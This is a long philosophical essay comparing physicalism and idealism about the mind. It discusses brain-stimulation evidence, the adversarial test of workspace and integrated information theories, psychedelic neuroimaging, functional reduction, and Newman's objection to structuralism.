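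Scanners may detect more complexity in the brain than people find in their own minds, and Kastrup again explains the surplus by unreported experiences, which people have but cannot notice. This makes his view hard to test. A kidney has a metabolism too, so it should also be part of how someone's inner life looks from outside, yet people who lose a kidney can still see color and motion. If Kastrup says that kidneys correspond to experiences we cannot notice, no discovery about which organs matter to experience could count against him.

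Hoffman and colleagues compare the pulse to swinging a racket in virtual tennis, which moves the ball only by changing voltages in the computer. They think a neuroscientist who stimulates V4 likewise acts on something unseen through an icon. In his 2025 essay for the Trace Institute, Hoffman compares the correlations between brains and experiences to a rooster that crows at sunrise without causing it. This comparison is weaker, because waking the rooster at midnight does not make the sun rise, whereas an experimenter can take away the experience of motion at will by stimulating V5.

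The tennis comparison allows interventions to work, but it creates a problem for Hoffman. Nobody sees V4 during the experiment, so something unperceived must be responding to the magnet. It must also have different parts or aspects that correspond to V4 and V5, since disrupting V4 has different effects from disrupting V5. Hoffman's essay describes the brain as our headset's "representation of how the headset is engineered". If so, we can learn something about the structure of what lies behind brains by perceiving them, which is hard to reconcile with his argument that evolution has kept us from perceiving that structure.

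### What interventions can show

Changing one thing and watching another can show that the second depends on the first. It does not show what the first is made of. Heating a sealed flask raises the pressure inside whether heat is molecular motion or, as many eighteenth-century scientists thought, a fluid. Views about the mind can disagree in the same way about V4:

| View | What V4 is | Why disrupting it removes color |
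|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Nerve cells | Seeing color is a process in the brain that needs those cells |
| Dualism | Nerve cells | By a law of nature, the cells produce color experiences in a separate mind |
| Micro-idealism | Nerve cells made of tiny experiences | The pulse disturbs the tiny experiences that make up the experience of color |
| Kastrup's idealism | How part of a person's mind looks from outside | Experiences outside that mind disrupt it |
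| Hoffman's idealism | An icon | Acting through the icon changes the agents behind it |

Some results would not fit all of these views. If people accurately described vivid experiences that occurred while their brains were completely inactive, this would refute the claim that experiences are brain processes. It would also be hard for Kastrup to explain, since he says that inner life must have an outward appearance in the body. Dualists who think that a mind can operate without a brain could explain it most easily.

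Or suppose that people with the same brain activity, in the same surroundings, reliably gave different reports about what they saw. Speech is a physical process, so something other than the known physical causes would have to be causing the difference. That would count against both causal closure and idealists who claim to leave physics unchanged.

If damage to V4 removed the experience of color in one person, of smell in another and nothing in a third, with no physical difference to explain it, that would be a problem for physicalists. It would also be a problem for anyone who thinks the brain is a reliable picture of the mind. Most findings about brains that would count against physicalism would therefore also count against a careful idealism.

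### A contest between two theories

A better theory of which brain activity goes with consciousness might seem to help answer this question. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests of such theories so far. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. Defenders of Tononi's integrated information theory expect consciousness to depend mainly on the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analyzed the data.

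The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for between half a second and a second and a half. The researchers scanned 120 of them with fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. There were three main predictions:

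- **What people saw.** From the electrodes at the back of the brain, a computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy. From the prefrontal electrodes it managed about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. The back of the brain also carried information about which way a face was turned. The prefrontal electrodes did not, although people could plainly see it.
- **How long they saw it.** Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the brain that lasted as long as the image, and 25 of 657 electrodes there showed it. Workspace theory predicted one burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern.
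- **How brain areas communicated.** Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, but the synchrony was brief. Workspace theory predicted brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex. The measure chosen in advance did not find it, though a different measure did.

Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results challenge both theories and declined to give a verdict. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the same theories in monkeys and mice.

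Even if one theory had clearly won, that would not have settled whether idealism is true. If workspace theory had passed every test, a physicalist could say that consciousness is the broadcasting of information, and Kastrup could say that the broadcast is what becoming aware of something looks like from outside. If integrated information theory had won, that would not obviously have favored physicalism, since Tononi holds that only consciousness exists intrinsically. Ferrante and colleagues point out that they tested the theories' claims about brain regions, not their mathematical or computational cores. A theorist could therefore keep the core and choose a different region. They could also change the metaphysics without changing any prediction.

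### Do psychedelics show that less brain means more mind?

Kastrup thinks that evidence from psychedelics does favor idealism. If experience is brain activity, he argues, a richer experience should involve more activity somewhere in the brain. Psychedelic drugs cause extraordinarily rich experiences, but he says that scans show mostly reduced activity. In *Dispelling straw-men* (Kastrup 2016), he contrasts this with dreams, in which merely dreaming of clenching a hand produces clearly detectable activity.

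This argument began with *Neural correlates of the psychedelic state as determined by fMRI studies* (Carhart-Harris, Erritzoe and colleagues, 2012). The researchers injected 15 people with a salt solution and then, in a second scan, with 2 milligrams of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. Five minutes after the psilocybin, people rated the intensity of its effects at 6.7 out of 10 on average. Blood flow fell in several regions that connect distant parts of the brain, and rose nowhere. It tended to fall more in people who reported stronger effects, with a correlation of −0.55 in one of these regions, the anterior cingulate cortex. Scans of blood oxygen in a separate group of 15 also showed only decreases.

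Other studies have found increases in brain activity, although Kastrup says in *Brain noise doesn't explain consciousness* that psychedelics increase activity "nowhere in the brain beyond measurement error". Carhart-Harris and colleagues themselves mention an earlier study in which the brain's use of glucose rose after psilocybin. They suggest that their results may differ from that study's because the glucose method averages over a much longer period. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* lists a study of ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, in which activity in the primary visual cortex rose while people were imagining things.

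The ayahuasca result suggests why the comparison with dreams may be misleading. A researcher who knows that someone is clenching a hand in a dream can look for the corresponding brain activity in one place at one time. The psilocybin scans were averaged over many minutes and 15 people, who presumably had different experiences at different moments. A brief local increase in activity that went with one person's vision could easily disappear in the average.

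### Less activity, or activity that is less in step?

Blood flow is only an indirect measure of neural activity. In *What Neuroimaging of the Psychedelic State Tells Us about the Mind-Body Problem*, Kastrup quotes researchers who advise putting more trust in MEG and in EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp. An MEG study of psilocybin in 15 men, summarized in *Psilocybin for Treating Psychiatric Disorders*, found weaker rhythms between 1 and 50 cycles per second in areas toward the back of the brain, and between 8 and 100 in frontal areas. Scientists call this desynchronization because MEG mainly detects large numbers of neurons acting together. An audience makes louder beats when it claps in time than when it claps just as often but out of step. So a weaker rhythm doesn't necessarily mean that neurons are less active.

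Some neurons may be more active. *Restructuring consciousness* attributes the drop to psilocybin exciting cells deep in the cortex that mainly inhibit other cells.

Researchers have also measured the diversity of brain signals, meaning roughly how varied and unpredictable they are. In *Misreporting and Confirmation Bias in Psychedelic Research*, published in Scientific American, Kastrup and Edward Kelly discuss a reanalysis of several experiments that found lower diversity than normal when people were less aware and higher diversity than normal under psychedelics. They object that the increases were tiny compared with the reductions, and that random activity cannot explain experiences that are often highly structured and meaningful. They are right that diversity alone would be a poor theory of what these experiences are like, since static on a television screen is also varied and unpredictable.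 They also allow that better measures might at least partly close the gap between the brain changes and the experiences.

Physicalists claim that an experience is a certain kind of brain process. This does not imply that a richer experience requires more blood or energy, or an increase in anything else that a scanner measures. *Restructuring consciousness* notes that, according to integrated information theory, inactive neurons can be as informative as active ones. Carhart-Harris and colleagues propose that the regions that became less active normally constrain thought, so thought runs more freely when their activity falls.

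Psychedelic experiences also depend on the brain in an ordinary way. The drugs act on a particular serotonin receptor, and Carhart-Harris and colleagues note that drugs binding more tightly to it are more potent, and that blocking it prevents the experience. However, according to *Exploring psychedelic-assisted therapy in the treatment of functional seizures*, a 2024 review, fMRI studies have given conflicting results about which networks change, and nobody has reliably linked those changes to what people feel.

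### Is the brain a valve?

The psychedelic evidence is also awkward for Kastrup. If brain activity is how experience looks from outside, we might expect a richer experience to look like more activity, which is the prediction he says physicalists get wrong. To explain why it should look like less, he and Kelly borrow the novelist Aldous Huxley's idea that the brain is a "reducing valve" that normally shuts out most of a larger mind. Psychedelics would then enrich experience by opening the valve.

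But less brain activity often means less experience, as far as anyone can tell. Strokes in V4 take away color experience, and anesthetics leave people unable to report anything. Anyone who treats the brain as a valve on consciousness has to specify in advance which reductions in activity open the valve and which just cause damage. Otherwise the theory can accommodate any result. The valve comparison also doesn't require idealism. Carhart-Harris and colleagues cite Huxley too, but they think the brain constrains its own activity.

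If the valve did let in something from a larger mind, people might learn things they could not have learned from their senses or memories. A researcher could put a random number in a sealed room and ask people who had taken psilocybin what it was. Repeated success under good controls would be strong evidence against physicalism as it stands, though a dualist could explain it as well as an idealist could. Kelly and Kastrup cite no such result in their article.

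Kastrup mentions a different test in *On the Plausibility of Idealism*. If physicalism is true, he says, consciousness ends when the body dies, whereas on his view only the separation between that person and the universal mind ends. The two views do differ here, but nobody who is permanently dead can report the result. Idealism in general doesn't make Kastrup's prediction either. On micro-idealism, your mind could end when your brain falls apart, even if each particle in it went on having experiences.

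## Which direction of reduction explains more?

Evidence about brains fits careful versions of both physicalism and idealism, so the choice between them depends on how much each can explain. The table compares the best attempts in each direction on the four tests for a reduction.

| Test | Reducing mind to matter | Reducing matter to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the base without the target | Passes. Scientists can describe neurons without mentioning experiences. | Varies. Hoffman describes his agents without mentioning space or mass, but phenomenalists end up borrowing their description of the base from physics. |
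| State the bridge | Done for what pain does. For how pain feels, there is at most an identity that nobody can derive. | Mostly a sketch, such as "some experience plays the role of mass". Hoffman's group states definite bridges, but the one for spin and mass conflicts with known particles. |
| Show that the target's facts and laws follow | Many facts about what mental states do follow. How they feel does not. | No known law of physics follows, unless the idealist copies it into the base first. |
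| Use a base that is simpler or has other support | Physics has a vast amount of support from outside the study of the mind. | Experiences certainly exist, but there is no independent evidence that electrons have them or that there is a universal mind. |

Nobody has finished a reduction in either direction. Physicalists have failed to derive one thing, the felt quality of experience, while idealists have failed to derive physics. Physicalism therefore seems to explain much more, but an idealist can reply that deriving physics from consciousness is only unfinished, whereas deriving felt quality from physics is impossible.

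### Why one direction might be open and the other closed

The idealist's best argument for this reply uses Kim's model of functional reduction:

1. We define physical things by what they do. Mass, for example, is whatever makes a body hard to accelerate and makes it attract other bodies.
2. If we define a thing by what it does, anything that does the same will count. So if experiences do what mass does, mass consists in experiences.
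3. We do not define experiences by what they do. Something could do everything that pain does without hurting.
4. So finding a brain process that does what pain does will not explain why pain hurts.
5. Matter may therefore reduce to mind even if mind does not reduce to matter.

Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, could not deduce what red looks like, but Chalmers says she could deduce every truth about water and genes from her physical knowledge. An imagined counterpart, Clara, knows every experience in the universe and what each one leads to, but has never studied physics. If some of those experiences behave as masses do, Clara can work out that there is mass, so she is not stuck in the way Mary is.

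Kastrup takes a simpler illustration from Gregg Rosenberg. Yellow looks more different from red than it does from orange. If we put a number on each such difference, we get a table of distances between colors. Someone who had only the table could not work out what the colors look like.

### What physicalists can say

A physicalist can hold that pain is nothing more than what it does. The argument depends on the explanatory gap being real, which David Lewis, for one, denied. If he was right, reduction is possible in principle in both directions, and physicalists have made much more progress in theirs.

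Other physicalists accept the gap but say that pain is identical to a brain process, even though nobody can derive the identity. Chalmers says opponents will find this "more akin to theft than to honest toil". Scientists normally treat a principle they cannot derive from anything deeper as a law of nature, and a law connects two different things. He concludes that these physicalists have given up on explaining consciousness the way biologists explain genes.

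Some physicalists try to explain why people believe in the gap. If our brains would produce this belief whether or not it was true, our holding it is poor evidence that it is true. Chalmers answers that such an explanation might remove an outside observer's reason for believing that I have experiences beyond what my brain does, but not my own reason, which comes from having them.

This answer is awkward for a realist idealist who leaves physics unchanged. Neuroscientists could then in principle explain every sentence idealists write about the gap by describing the writers' brain activity. The same sentences would have appeared if something non-mental had played the roles of mass and charge. The idealist can reply that in our world experiences did play those roles, and so caused the sentences. But what the experiences felt like would have made no difference to what the idealist wrote, unless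 Mørch is right that how an experience feels determines what it does.

Physicalists can also grant that anything that plays the role of mass is mass, and reply that this helps the idealist little, because anything else that could play the role would qualify too. The discovery that DNA plays the role of the gene explained much more, because chemists could describe DNA without mentioning heredity. Biologists could then use the way its bases pair to explain how a cell copies it. An idealist who says only that some experience plays the role of mass has no description of that experience apart from the role, and copying one from the equations of physics would only relabel the equations.

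So the argument removes an obstacle to reducing matter to mind, but it does not carry out any of the reduction.

### Could every experience be the same without a physical world?

The zombie argument asks whether all the physical facts could be as they are without any experience. We can run it in the other direction. Let E be the complete truth about experiences:

1. It is conceivable that E is true and there is no physical world.
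2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the facts about experience do not guarantee the physical facts, and idealism is false.
4. So idealism is false.

It seems easy to conceive of such a case. A demon might give everyone exactly the experiences they have now in a world with no earth, sun or human bodies. Idealists who use the zombie argument against physicalists accept that what is conceivable is possible, so they have to deny either that this case is really conceivable or that E is true in it.

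Anti-realist idealists deny that the case is conceivable. Phenomenalists already accept that tables would exist in a world where a demon caused all our experiences, and they will say the same of the earth. On this view, anyone who imagines the demon's world as lacking an earth has misdescribed it.

But Lewis would treat zombies the same way. He would say that a creature that does everything we do when we are in pain is in pain, and that anyone who imagines it without pain is confused. Most people find it as easy to imagine the demon's world without an earth as to imagine a zombie without pain. So an anti-realist who accuses Lewis of denying the obvious is open to the same charge.

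Realist idealists can agree that human experiences could be just as they are without a physical world and still keep their view, because they do not think that human experiences make up the physical world. For them, E also has to include the experiences of electrons, or of the universal mind. Whether E guarantees the physical facts depends on what it includes about those experiences.

Suppose E covers what the experiences do as well as how they feel. Then E contains everything Clara knows. If some of the experiences do exactly what masses and charges do, we cannot conceive of those experiences existing without mass or charge, just as we cannot conceive of a lock that is in the state that lets it open but is not unlocked.

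If E instead covers only how the experiences feel, it seems conceivable that the same feelings could have had different effects, or none, and that there could have been no mass. The realist can avoid this by adding causal facts to the base, but then the base is not purely mental. Or the realist can try to show that feelings determine their own effects. Mørch has argued this for pain, but nobody has shown it for anything that could be an electron's charge. So the reversed argument forces the realist to choose between a less pure idealism and an unsupported claim, but it doesn't refute realist idealism.

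Chalmers notes that realist idealists may treat it as a contingent fact that experiences play the physical roles. Something else could then play those roles in another possible world with the same physics, and idealism would still be true of ours.

### Newman's objection

Idealists who rely on roles have another problem. The role of mass involves acceleration, and acceleration involves space and time. If we define everything in physics by its role, including space and time, the roles refer only to one another. Physics then amounts to the claim that there are some things related in a certain pattern.

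Russell came close to this view in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), where he held that we can know nothing about the unperceived world except its structure. The Cambridge mathematician Max Newman objected to this in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), which began by explaining what it is for two things to have the same structure. If we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like acquaintance.

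Any four things, such as a spoon, a cloud, a dog and the Eiffel Tower, always have some relation that arranges them in a ring, so that each is related to exactly two others. We can simply define a relation that holds between the spoon and the cloud, the cloud and the dog, the dog and the tower, and the tower and the spoon, and between no other pairs.

There is also a relation that links the spoon to each of the other three things but links none of those three to one another. Four things form six pairs, and a relation may or may not hold within each pair, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. For every one of these patterns, some relation links the four things in that way. The statement "These four things have a ring structure" therefore gives us only the information that there are four of them.

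The same is true for a collection of any size and any structure that needs that many things. If all we know about the unperceived world is that some relation gives it a certain structure, then all we know is how many things it contains. We could learn nothing else about it by observation, as *Is Structure Not Enough* explains. But physicists have clearly discovered more than how many things there are.

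Newman thought it would not help to exclude relations defined only by listing pairs, which he called "fictitious". If four objects are named a, α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links a with each of the others and links no other pair. We can define this relation without a list, so it is trivial but not fictitious. We could try to exclude trivial relations as well, but Newman saw no way to tell which relations are important if we know only which things they connect.

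### What an idealist has to add

Newman's objection applies to an idealist who claims only that a universal mind's experience has the structure of physics. Any experience with enough parts has that structure under some relation, so the claim amounts only to saying that the experience has enough parts. For example, if a universal mind did nothing but hear an enormous number of different notes, some relation among the notes would have the structure of the whole of physics. By the standard of structure alone, those notes, or a big enough heap of sand, would make up a universe of stars and planets.

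To say more, the idealist has to specify which relation has the structure. Newman drew the same lesson for Russell, concluding that we must know directly what it is for two unperceived events to be next to each other in the causal order, and that we could have learned this only from our own perceptions. He added that once Russell admitted one kind of direct knowledge beyond structure, "the way is open for an attack from the idealist side", since we might know other things in the same way.

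According to Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup think Newman's objection shows that consciousness must have an intrinsic nature beyond structure. The physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica reaches a related conclusion with a different argument in *What makes you an observer?* (2025). He argues that if an observer were only structure, the memories in the observer's brain would not correlate with the outside world. Since we do learn about the world, he infers that the things in the structure have an essence of their own, which makes observers sentient.

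These arguments support the claim that there is more to the world than structure, but they do not show that everything beyond structure is mental. Physicalists can also specify which relations they mean. Carnap allowed only natural relations, a solution Chalmers endorses. Russell answered that we are directly acquainted with certain relations in space and time, and the philosopher Holger Lyre adds that our sense organs encode those relations. On either account, a physicalist can mean something definite by "next to" without supposing that it holds between experiences.

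An idealist needs a relation that we can feel. Kleiner's test is that a relation belongs to the structure of experience only if some felt feature survives exactly those changes that preserve the relation. Suppose you hear two notes an octave apart. If both rise by the same interval, you still hear an octave, but if only one rises, you don't. So something in your experience stays or goes with the mathematical relation between the notes. Relations made up by listing pairs will usually fail this test, because nothing in experience comes and goes with them.

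The test is less useful for irregular structures, as Kleiner acknowledges. If every item has a unique position, any rearrangement destroys the structure, and the test cannot distinguish that structure from a more complicated one. The structure of the universe may well be that irregular.

A cosmic idealist could claim that, in the universal mind, the felt relation between neighboring parts of a visual field has the structure of spacetime. This claim avoids Newman's objection because it could be false and so is not trivial. But it is a specific claim about what a universal mind feels, and there is no evidence for it.

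### Counting kinds and counting facts

Kastrup argues that idealism is simpler than physicalism because its only basic ingredient is consciousness, which we already know exists. He compares versions of the view that consciousness belongs to the whole universe and says we should prefer the one in which everything is mental if it "can account for all relevant facts".

Idealism needs fewer basic kinds of thing than dualism or Kim's position, which has physical things plus a mental residue. But physicalists who think that experiences are physical also need only one basic kind. Kastrup can say that we are more certain that experience exists than that matter does. This certainty extends only to experiences like ours, though, and his theory also requires the thoughts of a universal mind, which we know no more directly than we know atoms.

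The views can also be compared by how many basic facts they need. Any view that accepts physics needs its laws, its measured constants and the arrangement of the universe at some time. A physicalist such as Lewis needs nothing else. A physicalist who relies on underivable identities also needs principles that say which brain processes are which experiences. A realist idealist needs principles that say which experiences play which physical roles and, until someone solves the constitution problem, principles for how the basic minds give rise to ours. So the realist idealist needs more basic facts than Lewis, and there is no reason to think the idealist needs fewer than the physicalist with underivable identities.

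Kastrup's own list of questions for his view suggests the same. He asks how passing experiences arise in one lasting consciousness, why one person can't read another's thoughts, and why the world we perceive is so unlike the thoughts behind it. He also asks why brain activity matches experience so well, and how we can all share a world that we can't change by wishing. A physicalist has to explain the match between brain activity and experience too, but the shared world needs no special explanation if matter exists outside our minds.

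Anti-realist idealists do much worse on this count. Newman imagined a large white screen on which treating small patches with a chemical reveals bits of a red pattern. If the bits fit a set of concentric circles, we can reasonably infer that the circles continue across the untreated parts of the screen, and one sentence then describes the whole pattern. Someone who believes only in the visible bits, and in what would appear on each other patch if it were treated, needs a separate fact for every patch. Newman also mentions the astronomer James Jeans, who had used clues among the stars to work out how the solar system formed. If only perceived events were real, Newman says, those clues would be there merely to delude Jeans and his colleagues.

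### The record so far

Physicalists can point to a long series of successes. Scientists have explained temperature by molecular motion, light by electromagnetism and heredity by DNA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that straightforward reductions are rare, that nobody expects reduction to unify all the sciences soon, and that reduction may be more useful as a goal than as a description. Still, several of the successes overturned predictions that reduction would fail.

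The British philosopher C. D. Broad made two such predictions in 1925. He held that the behavior of living things involves more than mechanism, and that a "mathematical archangel" who knew everything about the structure of ammonia could not deduce its smell. Biologists have since proved him wrong about life, and a physicalist may expect him to be proved wrong about smell too.

Chalmers answers that Broad himself thought being alive just meant behaving in certain ways, but did not think this about smelling ammonia. So the success of biology is evidence that scientists can explain what people do when they smell ammonia and what they say about it, but it is not much evidence that anyone can derive the smell.

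Idealists have had no comparable successes in the three centuries since Berkeley and Leibniz. Hoffman's group has not derived a known law from its agents. The closest result is a theorem, described by McQueen and Müller, about how a lawful world could appear to an observer. But the theorem does not pick out our laws, and its self states need not be mental.

A realist idealist can reply that idealists can also claim the successes of physics. If molecules consist of experiences, the gas law still follows from the motion of molecules. This is correct, but physicalists should also accept that the derivation does not depend on whether molecules consist of experiences. Much of the explanatory record therefore supports physics, which both sides accept, rather than physicalism.

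The record does favor physicalists when it comes to the mind. A neurologist who knows which side of a patient's brain is injured near V4 can predict which half of the visual field will lose its color. Nobody has predicted anything about electrons from how an experience feels. The kinetic theory led physicists to correct the ideal gas law, but no idealist's discovery about experience has led them to correct an equation.
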